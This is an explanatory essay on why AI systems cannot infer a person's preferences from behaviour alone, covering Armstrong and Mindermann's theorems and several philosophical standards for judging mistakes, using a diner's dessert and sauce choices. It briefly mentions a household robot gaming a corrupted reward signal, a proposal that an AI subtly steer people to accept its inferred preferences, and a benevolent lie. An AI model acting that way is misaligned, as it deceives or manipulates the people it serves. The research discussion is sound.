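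The assistant can honour one of the diner's habits with little harm, but not the other. If it treats her habit of picking the first dish on the menu as a real preference, it can put the curry, which she likes best, at the top and satisfy both preferences. If it treats her orders of the sauce as a real preference, it will serve her the nuts she is trying to avoid. Another commenter put a similar case to Armstrong: someone who wants something sweet but asks for a cucumber, wrongly thinking it sweet, will get the cucumber. The reply under the post was that a bias is more like wanting something sweet except between two and three in the afternoon, which a shop can handle by closing for an hour. That works for an odd restriction on what someone wants, but it doesn't help a person who is wrong about what she is asking for.

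## Why behaviour alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences

An assistant has to know which of the diner's choices are mistakes before it can stop ordering the sauce and keep the Sunday dinners. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that no record of her choices is enough to identify the mistakes, even one that covers everything she would do in every possible situation. They also argue that choosing the simplest explanation of the record doesn't help.

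### One equation with two unknowns

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by her reward function R, her planner p and her policy π, which lists what she does in each situation. The planner can turn any reward function into a policy, and it contains all her reasoning along with all her biases and lapses. Applying it to her own reward function gives her behaviour:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

The assistant observes only π, and any pair (p, R) that satisfies the equation is compatible with what it observes. Even if the assistant already knew π completely, so that it could predict everything she will do and would learn nothing by watching her for longer, it would still have to split π into p and R. This is like having to find two numbers when you know only that they add up to 12.

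According to their Theorem 1, for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into π. The proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The diner's behaviour is therefore compatible with every reward function, whether she loves dessert, hates it, or cares only about the number of forks on the table.

Researchers already knew that inverse reinforcement learning leaves some ambiguity about the reward. The zero and the unit of the reward scale are arbitrary, as they are for utility, but this is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity in Theorem 1 remains, because a planner that ignores its input can do so in every environment.

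A system that reasons with probabilities has the same gap to fill. To judge how well a reward function explains her behaviour, it has to add up over all the planners she might have:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The last factor is the probability of each planner before we observe any behaviour, and somebody has to supply it. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

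### Three degenerate explanations of a dessert

Suppose the diner faces only two situations. At noon she declines dessert for the evening, and at nine she orders it. Armstrong and Mindermann give a recipe for building three explanations out of any policy, and for hers it produces these:

| Explanation | Planner | Rewards at noon | Rewards at nine | What an assistant maximising the reward would do |
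|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns "decline at noon, order at nine" for every reward function | Decline 0, order 0 | Decline 0, order 0 | Anything, since every action scores the same |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | Decline 1, order 0 | Decline 0, order 1 | Exactly what she does |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Decline −1, order 0 | Decline 0, order −1 | The opposite of what she does |

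All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly. Under the indifferent explanation, she wants nothing and just follows her routine. Under the greedy one, she wants whatever she does, so she can never make a mistake. Under the anti-greedy one, she makes a mistake every time she acts and loses a point for each. These explanations are degenerate because nobody would accept them as an account of a person.

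A designer could exclude all three by name, but variants would remain, such as a planner that is greedy at noon and indifferent at nine.

Even plausible explanations of the same behaviour can conflict. If present bias explains why she declined dessert at noon but ordered it at nine, then she cares more about feeling fresh in the morning, and ordering it was the mistake. But perhaps she did want dessert, and declined at noon only to sound disciplined. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a more alarming example, in which an AI infers that coffee drinkers don't really want coffee and drink it because of some limitation. By the same reasoning, the AI might infer that people really want heroin, since they would seek more after trying it, and that their failure to try it is the mistake.

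### How much the assistant can lose

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents that see a corrupted version of the true reward. One example is a household robot that registers maximum reward when it stands in the shower, because doing so short-circuits its sensor. If any corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the reward for showering or the reward for baking cakes is false. They proved a lower bound on such agents' regret, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to a biased person's behaviour, which they treat as a corrupted signal in the same sense. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could incur.

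The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose the assistant decides about dessert on ten evenings, and the diner gets 1 for each evening with dessert and 0 for each without. The mirror image swaps these values. If the assistant orders dessert on seven evenings, it scores 7 under the original and 3 under the mirror image. The maximum under either is 10, so its regret is 3 under the original and 7 under the mirror image. The two scores always add up to 10, so at least one regret is 5 or more, while the worst possible policy has a regret of 10. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example with two states, where no policy does better in the worst case than alternating between them, and alternating loses half the attainable value.

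Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is not surprising, because allowing every corruption removes any link between the observed reward and the true one. A reviewer for NIPS (2018), the machine learning conference where Armstrong and Mindermann's paper appeared, thought that transferring the theorem took little work and advised them to emphasise their results about simplicity more. The bound also concerns only the worst case. The assistant could do better on average if it had any reason to think the original reward function more likely than its mirror image, and simplicity is the obvious candidate.

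### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists also face theories that no data can separate. In Armstrong's example, tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Physicists ignore the angels because they add nothing. We might hope that the same principle, Occam's razor, rules out the degenerate explanations of behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument has two steps:

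- Any compatible pair is enough to reproduce the behaviour, because a short instruction applies the planner to the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
- A few lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy pair, for example, needs a rule that gives 1 to any action that matches π and 0 to the rest, and a loop that finds the highest-scoring action.

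Suppose the shortest program for the diner's behaviour is a million bits long, the instruction that applies a planner takes 50 bits, and building the indifferent pair from that program takes another 100. Then every compatible pair needs at least 999,950 bits and the indifferent pair needs at most 1,000,100, so it is at most 150 bits longer than the shortest compatible pair. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, since its planner runs about as fast as the program it copies.

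A separate result is that behaviour cannot determine the sign of the rewards. If a planner and a set of rewards together fit the behaviour, all the rewards can be multiplied by −1 and the planner changed to multiply them by −1 again before using them. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the new program is barely longer. If the diner's true rewards are 5 for dessert and 8 for a fresh morning, the flipped ones are −5 and −8. An assistant that uses the flipped rewards to choose between the two for her will always choose dessert, and it will deny her both if it can.

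Even a small difference in length can strongly favour one pair. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if the flip adds ten bits, the flipped pair starts out about a thousand times less likely. But the true pair could equally be the longer one, because flipping the flipped pair gives back the original. Observing more behaviour never changes these odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. Armstrong points out that this is harmless in physics, where a scientist can make the same predictions with or without the angels. But an assistant acts on the reward function, and the two pairs would lead it to take opposite actions.

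Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that Occam's razor selects a degenerate explanation also requires the reasonable explanation to be clearly longer. They conjecture that it is, for three reasons. First, a reasonable explanation has to specify the exact size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation would have to imply how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, a reasonable explanation reflects judgements that vary between people and cultures. Third, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

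These arguments show that the reasonable pair is long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. Human behaviour is complicated too, and perhaps the shortest program that reproduces it computes what the person wants and then how she falls short. Then the reasonable pair would be the simplest, and the degenerate pairs, which have to contain the behaviour, would be slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann don't rule this out. The reviewer who wanted more on simplicity had objected that an earlier draft didn't justify the assumption, but found the explanation in their reply convincing. The result about signs holds even if the conjecture is false.

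### How much depends on the programming language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as you like. For example, a language could represent the reasonable pair with the single character 0 and every other pair with millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which steps like applying a planner or reversing a sign take short programs. How short these programs must be is a matter of intuition. The NIPS reviewer objected that the draft put no upper limit on this allowance, and that the number of pairs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with it. An allowance of 150 bits could admit an enormous number of pairs.

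The theorem does have this gap, but it doesn't solve the designer's problem. In ordinary science, the choice of language matters less as data come in, because the evidence eventually outweighs any initial advantage the language gives one theory. Compatible pairs all fit the data equally well, so here the advantage is permanent. To give it to the reasonable pair, the designer has to choose a language that already reflects what people find reasonable.

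### Testing the premises

The whole argument rests on four premises:

- A person's behaviour is the output of a planner applied to a reward function.
- The assistant has nothing but her behaviour to go on.
- Nothing rules out any planner in advance, apart from a preference for short descriptions.
- Explanations that fit her behaviour equally well can call for different actions.

People may not have a separate planner and reward function, and Armstrong accepts this. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he compares his approach with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we attribute beliefs and desires to something in order to predict it, whereas Armstrong attributes preferences to people in order to satisfy them. If the brain has no such division, the designer's problem gets worse, because there is no correct split to discover and she has to decide what to count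 as a preference.

The premise about different actions holds only for some uses of the learned reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when engineers want a robot to imitate a skilled demonstrator, it doesn't matter much whether the inferred rewards are the demonstrator's real ones. The greedy explanation would be adequate for that purpose. The difference matters when a system is supposed to serve someone better than her own choices do.

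The other two premises are easier to attack, since designers usually have more evidence than bare choices and know something about how people think.

### Speech, regret and brains

In a simple version of the problem, two possible worlds would produce the same archive of someone's past but call for different actions. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that any procedure that uses only the archive fails at least half the time in one of these worlds, and that more data of the same kind won't help. Reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified restrictions on the possible worlds can separate the two worlds, but someone has to judge whether a statement is reliable or a restriction is justified.

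Suppose the diner wakes up tired at seven and says she regrets the dessert. Her words are also behaviour, so the same explanations can fit them. The greedy explanation gives her a reward for saying them, and the indifferent planner includes them in its list. Even if she is sincere, someone with present bias tends to regret a treat the next morning, because the pleasure is over and the tiredness is happening now. To conclude from her regret that ordering the dessert was a mistake, the designer has to assume that she judges better at seven in the morning than at nine at night.

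Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is acting as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These opposite preferences produce the same action here. Looking inside her head might help to tell them apart. If Alice were a computer program, a reader of her code could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

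The reader has to trust that the variable names mean what they seem to mean, and brains don't have variable names. Armstrong develops this point in *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes knowing an agent's algorithm from knowing which parts of it are beliefs and which are preferences. Swapping the two labels can leave the diagram of the algorithm unchanged. He suggests adding assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, but leaves open whether a few of these would be enough for human brains. One commenter, who was more hopeful, argued that a hockey match is easier to describe if you separate what each team wants from how it plays, because you then need to change only one thing when the teams switch ends. An AI might find the same separation useful for the same reason.

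### What people agree on

People often agree about whether someone has made a mistake. Nearly everyone would say that a man searching his pockets for the keys in his hand has made one. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour alone. A designer can use these shared assumptions, which few people will dispute.

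In harder cases, people don't agree on what counts as a mistake. In 1984 Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing arguments. People also find it much easier to recognise a mistake than to write down a rule for recognising one.

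Language models learn from human writing, so they may have absorbed many of these shared judgements about what counts as a mistake. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests, however, that language models can infer the wrong preferences from accounts of behaviour, so studies that describe loss aversion as a bias may make the models more loss averse. A designer who relies on a model's judgements still has to check them against people's.

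### Assuming a planner

The most common way to get an answer is to restrict the planners. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) describes the exchange in terms of information: the pair (p, R) contains more than π does, but someone who knows both p and π can deduce R. The diner's two choices show how much the answer depends on the planner. They already give a different result under each of three simple assumptions:

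| Assumed planner | What her choices then imply | Which choice was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| She discounts hyperbolically, with k = 0.1 | A fresh morning is worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much as dessert | Ordering at nine |
| She chooses well at nine, but declines at noon to seem disciplined | Dessert is worth more than a fresh morning | Declining at noon |
| She chooses with Boltzmann noise and doesn't discount | The two are worth the same | Neither |

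The first row follows from the discounting formula. At noon she prefers the morning, so the morning's value divided by 2.9 must exceed the dessert's divided by 1.9. At nine she prefers dessert, so the dessert must be worth more than half as much as the morning. Two choices narrow the ratio of the two values this much only because the planner is already fixed.

Stronger assumptions about how a person chooses generally let an observer learn more about her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If an observer assumes only that her average loss per decision shrinks to zero, he can learn her favourite action in each situation but nothing general about how she ranks the others. If he assumes she is Boltzmann rational, he can bound the error in the whole reward function. But to be perfectly Boltzmann rational, she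 would have to know the exact value of every action, and people don't know this.

Even when the planner is fixed, more than one reward function usually fits the behaviour. Skalse and Abate work out what ambiguity remains under the standard planners, and add that any planner simple enough to write down will be wrong to some extent. A complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

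*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an observer who can't rule out either of two kinds of user may be unable to tell them apart by their choices. Suppose one restaurant serves good meals 90% of the time and another 50%. A user with distorted perception recognises a good meal 80% of the time and mistakes a bad one for good 30% of the time, so the meals seem good to her 75% of the time at the first restaurant and 55% at the second. A user with accurate perception, whose restaurants really do serve good meals 75% and 55% of the time, would make the same choices. An observer who sees only the choices, and not how the meals turned out, can only guess which user he is watching.

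They found a test that works for a different bias, confirmation bias. A user with this bias explains away bad results from an option she already believes in. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives it up, while the biased one keeps choosing it. The observer can make the test as reliable as he likes, given enough failures and a user who was confident enough at the start. But he is only choosing between two models of the user that he started with. Theorem 1 still applies, because a complete policy already includes how she would respond to the failures, and other planners could produce the same response.

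Designers can also let a system learn the planner and the preferences together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with language models as the choosers. The learned model predicts new choices better than one that assumes the language models choose optimally on the preferences they were meant to have. This is good evidence about how they choose, but it can't be used to distinguish between combinations of planner and preferences that predict the same choices.

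### Every correction contains an assumption

In *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong defines a normative assumption as anything that distinguishes between compatible pairs. It could be a list of biases, a probability for each planner, or the assumption that people are fully rational. A designer who doesn't correct for irrationality is therefore still making a normative assumption.

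A short assumption can be enough to pick out a complicated reward function. Armstrong imagines a procedure that searches an agent's code for a component that scores outcomes and another that uses those scores to choose actions. It then returns the scores. This would work for some artificial agents, however complicated the scores were. It would find no such components in a human brain and would return zero, so Armstrong wants a longer version that includes assumptions about how people work.

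Horter and colleagues explicitly assume that people have true preferences, which their expressed preferences may hide. Their method changes β when a comparison looks biased. Without that assumption, the adjustment would just be a different way of fitting the data.

The assistant's designer makes such an assumption whenever she sets aside one of the diner's deviations. If she subtracts the advantage a dish gets from being listed first, she assumes that the diner doesn't enjoy letting the menu decide. If she has the assistant refuse to order dessert at nine, she assumes that the diner's judgement at noon should override the diner's judgement at nine. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards for deciding which deviations to remove, and she has to choose one.

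An assistant can sometimes act without first deciding whether a person's choice reflects a mistake or a preference. A diner may order a sauce because she thinks it has no nuts, or because she likes it enough not to care that it does. In either case, the assistant can tell her about the nuts and let her order.

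## Standards for calling a deviation a mistake

At noon the diner asks for no dessert that evening, and at nine she orders one. The assistant's designer might use different standards to judge which choice, if either, was a mistake. To compare them, suppose again that dessert is worth 5 to the diner, waking up fresh at seven is worth 8, and she discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.1.

### Consistent choice

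The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel wanted to judge how well off people are from what they choose, without a theory of what they really want. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they describe a choice situation by its menu X and its circumstances d. The circumstances include the hour, the wording and the order of the dishes, which can affect what someone picks but aren't part of what she gets. If C(X, d) is the set of options she is willing to pick, then x is unambiguously better than y when

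$$y \notin C(X,d) \quad \text{for every } (X,d) \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

By this standard, x is better than y for a diner if she never picks y when x is available. If she takes curry over soup wherever the menu lists them, curry is better for her. If she takes whichever of pasta and pizza is listed first, neither is better, so her habit doesn't produce a false preference as it did under the Boltzmann rule.

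Bernheim and Rangel proved that this relation never cycles, even when a person's choices do, provided the record covers every menu. The car buyer picks B over A, C over B and A over C, but she still has to buy one when a dealer offers her all three. If she buys A, she has picked A with B available, which breaks the cycle because B is no longer unambiguously better than A.

The rule gives no verdict on the dessert, because she chooses differently at noon and at nine. With k at 0.1, this happens whenever the fresh morning is worth between about 1.5 and 2 times as much as the dessert, and for her it is worth 1.6 times as much. Observing more of her choices would widen this range. If she also had to choose a week ahead, she would decline dessert whenever the morning was worth at least 1.06 times as much, so the range would run from about 1.06 to 2.

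Excluding a choice situation can add rankings but never remove them, so Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst exclude some. Their example is an American in London who looks left before stepping into the road, although he knows that the traffic comes from the right. They exclude this choice because he failed to notice what mattered, so it doesn't show that he wants a car to hit him. A designer can similarly exclude the diner's orders of the sauce, because she didn't know what was in it. That leaves the occasions when she knew about the nuts and refused.

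This standard can't identify a mistake until someone decides which choices to exclude. If the diner picks x from a menu, then by definition nothing on that menu is unambiguously better than x, so no choice that stays in the record can be a mistake. If the designer drops the diner's choice at nine, dessert becomes the worse option, and if the designer drops her choice at noon, it becomes the better one. Bernheim and Rangel argue that exclusions should rest on evidence about how someone reached a choice, such as whether she noticed and understood her options, and that the analyst should otherwise leave the options unranked. This works for the sauce, because one question would reveal the diner's false belief. It gives no reason to drop either dessert choice, because she understood her options both times. An economist can accept having no ranking, but an assistant still has to decide whether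 to order the dessert.

### A rational self behind the choices

Many behavioural economists identify mistakes by assuming that people have consistent preferences but that psychological errors prevent them from acting on those preferences. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with better attention, knowledge, reasoning and self-control. On this approach, the analyst works out what a person really prefers by estimating her errors and correcting for them.

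Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker worked out a method for this in 2001. They took people's answers to questions about gambles and corrected them for typical amounts of loss aversion and for the way people misjudge probabilities. The diner's risotto, for example, scored 0.75 because she was indifferent between it and a 75% chance of curry with soup otherwise. Now suppose that she treats soup as a loss compared with the risotto she could have had, and that losses count double. Her indifference then means that

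$$0.75\,(1-u) = 2 \times 0.25\,u$$

and the utility u of risotto is 0.6. If loss aversion is one of her values, though, 0.75 was right all along.

For dessert, the analyst removes the hyperbolic discounting and compares 8 with 5. Ordering at nine was the mistake.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the assumption behind this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They say it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no psychological theory describes such an agent or explains where its preferences would come from. They imagine a man in a cafeteria who wants cake more when it is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect attention, memory and reasoning, he may still find the cake more tempting there, and he need not be making any error. Correcting his reasoning therefore doesn't produce a single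 true preference between cake and fruit. The diner at nine could likewise know every relevant fact, reason flawlessly and still want dessert.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to them in the same year, in *On the Econ within*. He argued that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner agent, because preferences free of identifiable mistakes are better evidence of what is good for someone. This is a good defence of correcting for the nuts, because the designer can point to the mistake. It doesn't justify correcting for present bias unless she has an independent reason to think that weighing the next hour heavily is an error. Constant discounting is tidier than hyperbolic discounting, but no evidence shows that it reflects how the diner really feels about time.

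### Full information and reflection

A woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, uses her to explain why so many philosophers tie a person's good to what she would want if she were better informed. He traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the best judge between two pleasures is someone who knows both. Later versions differ in what they add to the knowledge:

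- Richard Brandt accepted the desires that would survive if the person repeatedly and vividly confronted the relevant facts and reasoned correctly about them. He called this process cognitive psychotherapy.
- John Harsanyi called a person's preferences true if she would have them with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and the state of mind best suited to choosing rationally.
- Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of the person would want the actual, less informed person to want. In his example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, but his informed self would want him to want clear fluids.

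Under each of these standards, ordering the sauce was a mistake. The verdict on dessert depends on why she orders it. If she can't vividly imagine at nine how tired she will be at seven, Brandt's process might remove the desire. If she imagines it perfectly but cares less because it is ten hours away, the desire will remain. Harsanyi's condition about her state of mind could favour the preference she has at noon, when the dessert isn't in front of her, but somebody has to decide that her state of mind is better at noon. Railton's informed self would probably also favour her noon preference, unless it shares her impatience.

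Critics doubt that a fully informed person is possible. David Velleman argued in 1988 that we can represent the same facts in many ways, such as in words or pictures, that may arouse different desires, and that no single way is correct. Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could hold the first-hand experience of every possible life in mind at once, because living some lives requires not knowing what the others are like. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that someone with all that knowledge might differ so much from the actual person that her opinion would carry no special authority. All three objections are strongest when someone has to compare whole lives. They have less force in the case of the diner, who only needs to learn one fact about nuts to reconsider the sauce and will be the same person afterwards.

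David Enoch raised a different problem in *Why Idealize?* (2005). It makes sense to check that your watch's battery is charged, because there is a correct time and a good watch tracks it. But if your watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no point in checking the battery. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why we should improve those desires before consulting them. Enoch concluded that philosophers who do so are either tracking some independent standard of value or adjusting their theory until it gives the answers they like.

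Sobel doubts the charge of rigging. Critics often complain that nobody could find out what a fully informed person would want, so such a person would be a poor choice for anyone who already had answers in mind. Sobel idealises because he thinks a desire should be a response to what the option is really like. For example, someone who wants to know her favourite ice cream cleanses her palate between flavours and varies the order so that she tastes each one properly. She does this without assuming that one of them is objectively best. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

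Sobel's analogy gives the designer a reason to correct the diner's beliefs about her options, but much less reason to correct her impatience. One of his rules for the tasting is that the taster should be equally hungry for each flavour, but the rule doesn't specify how hungry. The diner's choices at noon and at nine differ partly in how hungry she is.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar standard for an AI that acts for all of humanity. The AI would follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. In his simplest example, a man wants a diamond and chooses box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. For harder cases, Yudkowsky considered how uncertain the extrapolation is, how much it contradicts itself, and how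 far it is from anything the person would recognise now. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. The diner's extrapolated wish about dessert depends largely on what kind of person she wishes to be, and she may not have decided that.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith once leaned towards views of this sort, which he calls idealizing subjectivism. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) raises three worries about them. The first is indeterminacy, because there are many ways to idealise a person and they may lead to different values. The second is circularity, since a person who picks one by consulting her values is using what the procedure was supposed to settle. The third is passivity, because if she always defers to a hypothetical self, she may never take responsibility for deciding. A modest reply is to idealise in small steps. A tired person can sleep before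 making a decision and, once rested, judge what to improve next. This removes the most obvious problems, but different first steps could still lead to different results. Carlsmith keeps one claim from the original view, that people can choose the wrong means to something they already value. The diner's order of the sauce is a mistake of this kind.

### The person's own meta-preferences

A smoker may wish he didn't want cigarettes. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes using such wishes as the standard, so an influence on a person's choices counts as a bias only if they, at some level, regard it as one. He distinguishes influences people disown, such as prejudice, from properties they want their decisions to have, such as consistency over short periods.

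If the diner wants to be consistent from noon to nine, her reversal was a bias. But the assistant can't tell from this wish alone which choice to change, because asking for dessert at noon would have been just as consistent. It also needs to know what else she wants to change about herself. If she would like to crave sweets less in the evening, the mistake was at nine, and if she would like to be less strict with herself, it was at noon.

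A meta-preference can also be too broad. Armstrong retells a joke in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waitress tells him there is also cherry. Most people would not want an option they reject to affect their choice in this way. But a guest who takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy has a good reason to let the largest piece affect her choice. Armstrong handles this with a preference one level higher that endorses the exception. He stops at three levels above ordinary preferences because with more levels the process might never converge.

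Armstrong later developed the idea into a research agenda for building a single utility function out of one person's preferences. It starts from what he calls partial preferences, each of which compares two situations in the person's mental model that differ in only one way, such as whether she is rich or poor. His normative assumption is that these are her preferences by definition. The system identifies them partly by asking short hypothetical questions, since a long conversation could create preferences she didn't already have. It then groups similar preferences, extends them to new situations, weights them by how strongly she holds them, and adds them up.

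Meta-preferences raise or lower these weights. In the earlier proposal a higher-level preference always overruled a lower one, but here a strong desire can prevail despite a weak meta-preference against it. Suppose the diner's desire for dessert has a weight of 6, her desire for a fresh morning has a weight of 5, and she disapproves of her evening cravings. If her disapproval halves the weight of dessert, the fresh morning outweighs it by 5 to 3. If her disapproval reduces that weight by only a tenth, dessert still outweighs the fresh morning, by 5.4 to 5.

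The result also depends on when the system collects the preferences. Armstrong wants a function for a person at roughly one moment, and considers averaging over a period around it. A short period gives passing urges too much influence, while a long one allows more time for her values to drift or for someone to manipulate them. Averaging over the hour around nine could favour dessert, but averaging over the whole day might not.

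False beliefs are easier to classify as mistakes. If someone wants to date a particular person because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the system keeps his desires for happiness and respect but steers him away from that person. It doesn't remove a desire just because it is wicked, and Armstrong accepts that a bigoted person's utility function will be bigoted.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* criticises the agenda for having too many hand-designed parts. It compares this to image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features before larger models with hardly any hand-designed features did better. It also questions the standard itself, because people often say things about how one should reason about preferences that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them. Extra layers of such reasoning may therefore make the outcome worse.

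When another critic objected that many people have terrible meta-preferences, Armstrong answered that he would give more weight to those people's ordinary preferences. This is sensible, but it means that the designer decides when a person's view of her own mistakes stops counting. Carlsmith raises the underlying problem that a person's views about procedure don't obviously deserve more authority than her views about particular things. For example, the diner's evening craving is as much hers as her disapproval of it.

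People may also reject the preferences an AI attributes to them. Armstrong expects that if an AI told someone what she really preferred, she would almost inevitably say no. He suggests involving people in building the function, and possibly even having the AI subtly steer them towards accepting it once everyone is confident that it is safe. A reader objected that people who discovered the steering would trust the AI less. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) requires the user's consent. She may authorise a system to bring her immediate actions into line with her higher-order goals, but nobody else should define or enforce those goals for her.

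### An outside standard

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that people can hold harmful preferences consistently and even approve of them, so an AI shouldn't take its most basic standards from preferences at all. They propose minimum standards that apply whatever people want. The AI's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, and it must do so within the constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Good results don't justify breaking a constraint, and if no answer satisfies all of them, the AI should refuse. For example, an assistant may help to write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial.

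Each part of the floor has a test that doesn't depend on approval. Developers can check accuracy against the facts, honesty against the probabilities the model assigns, and competence against an outcome they specify in advance. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" mainly to mean that an AI shouldn't help people evade rules that apply predictably to everybody, and they don't claim that every law is just. Above the floor, they want AI systems to adapt to local conventions and to the many value trade-offs, such as individualism against collectivism, where no external test shows that one side is right.

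They support the proposal with surveys, which are not always direct evidence of people's values. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten respondents report that getting a job through personal connections is common, but people can report a practice that they resent. A finding about bribes is more direct evidence: fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that accepting one on duty is never justifiable. UNICEF figures that they cite show how much behaviour and endorsement can differ. Roughly 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30% of adults think that physical punishment is necessary. Armstrong's standard could therefore exclude some of this behaviour because people do it without endorsing it, but it would keep the rest, which the floor's defenders also want to exclude.

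The floor alone doesn't decide whether the diner should have dessert, because eating it violates none of the constraints. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which outcome counts, and they treat a dispute about the goal as a legitimate trade-off. But elsewhere they describe present bias as letting immediate rewards dominate people's more reflective preferences, and they deny that late-night scrolling reveals a preference for losing sleep. They want AI to follow the values people aspire to rather than the ones they reveal. This seems to favour the diner's preference at noon, though it relies on an idea of her reflective self and not on any of the external tests.

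The floor does restrict what the assistant may do about either choice. It can't tell her at nine that the kitchen has run out of dessert, even if the lie would give her a better morning, and it can't try to please her by saying that dessert won't affect her sleep. Kazeev and Phan regard these as two versions of the same fault, since the first deceives her for a good outcome and the second for her approval. They make honesty a constraint because a system that only maximised outcomes would learn to tell helpful lies.

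Critics could say that the floor is a product of one culture, the modern West. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of it belongs to some tradition, but they reply that the floor's targets can be checked against reality. A claim about vaccines can be checked this way, whereas they see no comparable test for a view about gender roles. The distinction is clear for accuracy but weaker for competence, because developers have to choose an outcome before they can measure it. Even where an external test for a quality exists, it doesn't prove that the quality should override what people want. Kazeev and Phan also argue that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate beliefs, honesty, competence and predictable rules. That gives most people a reason to accept the floor most of the time, but someone whose goal is served by a lie has less reason to accept it.

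They also reply to Yudkowsky that his extrapolation already assumes more knowledge and better thinking, so they see accuracy and competence as part of his proposal, and add that developers can test both today. The two proposals could conflict over honesty. If idealised humanity approved of a benevolent lie, an AI that followed Yudkowsky's standard would tell it, even though the floor rules it out.

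### Where the verdicts agree and where they split

| Standard | Ordering the sauce with nuts | Ordering dessert at nine | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent choice | A mistake, once the designer excludes uninformed choices | No verdict | Which choice situations to exclude |
| Rational self | A mistake | A mistake | A list of errors and their sizes |
| Full information | A mistake | Depends on whether the desire survives vivid knowledge of the morning | What to idealise, and how |
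| Meta-preferences | A mistake | A mistake only if she disowns the craving strongly enough | How much weight meta-preferences get |
| Outside floor | A mistake that the assistant must not encourage | No violation, though its defenders lean towards noon | The goal, if she hasn't settled it |

The diner's order is a mistake by each of the standards because she already wants to avoid nuts and doesn't know the sauce contains them. Once she learns this, she will change her order without changing her values. A designer can correct this kind of mistake without first choosing between the standards.

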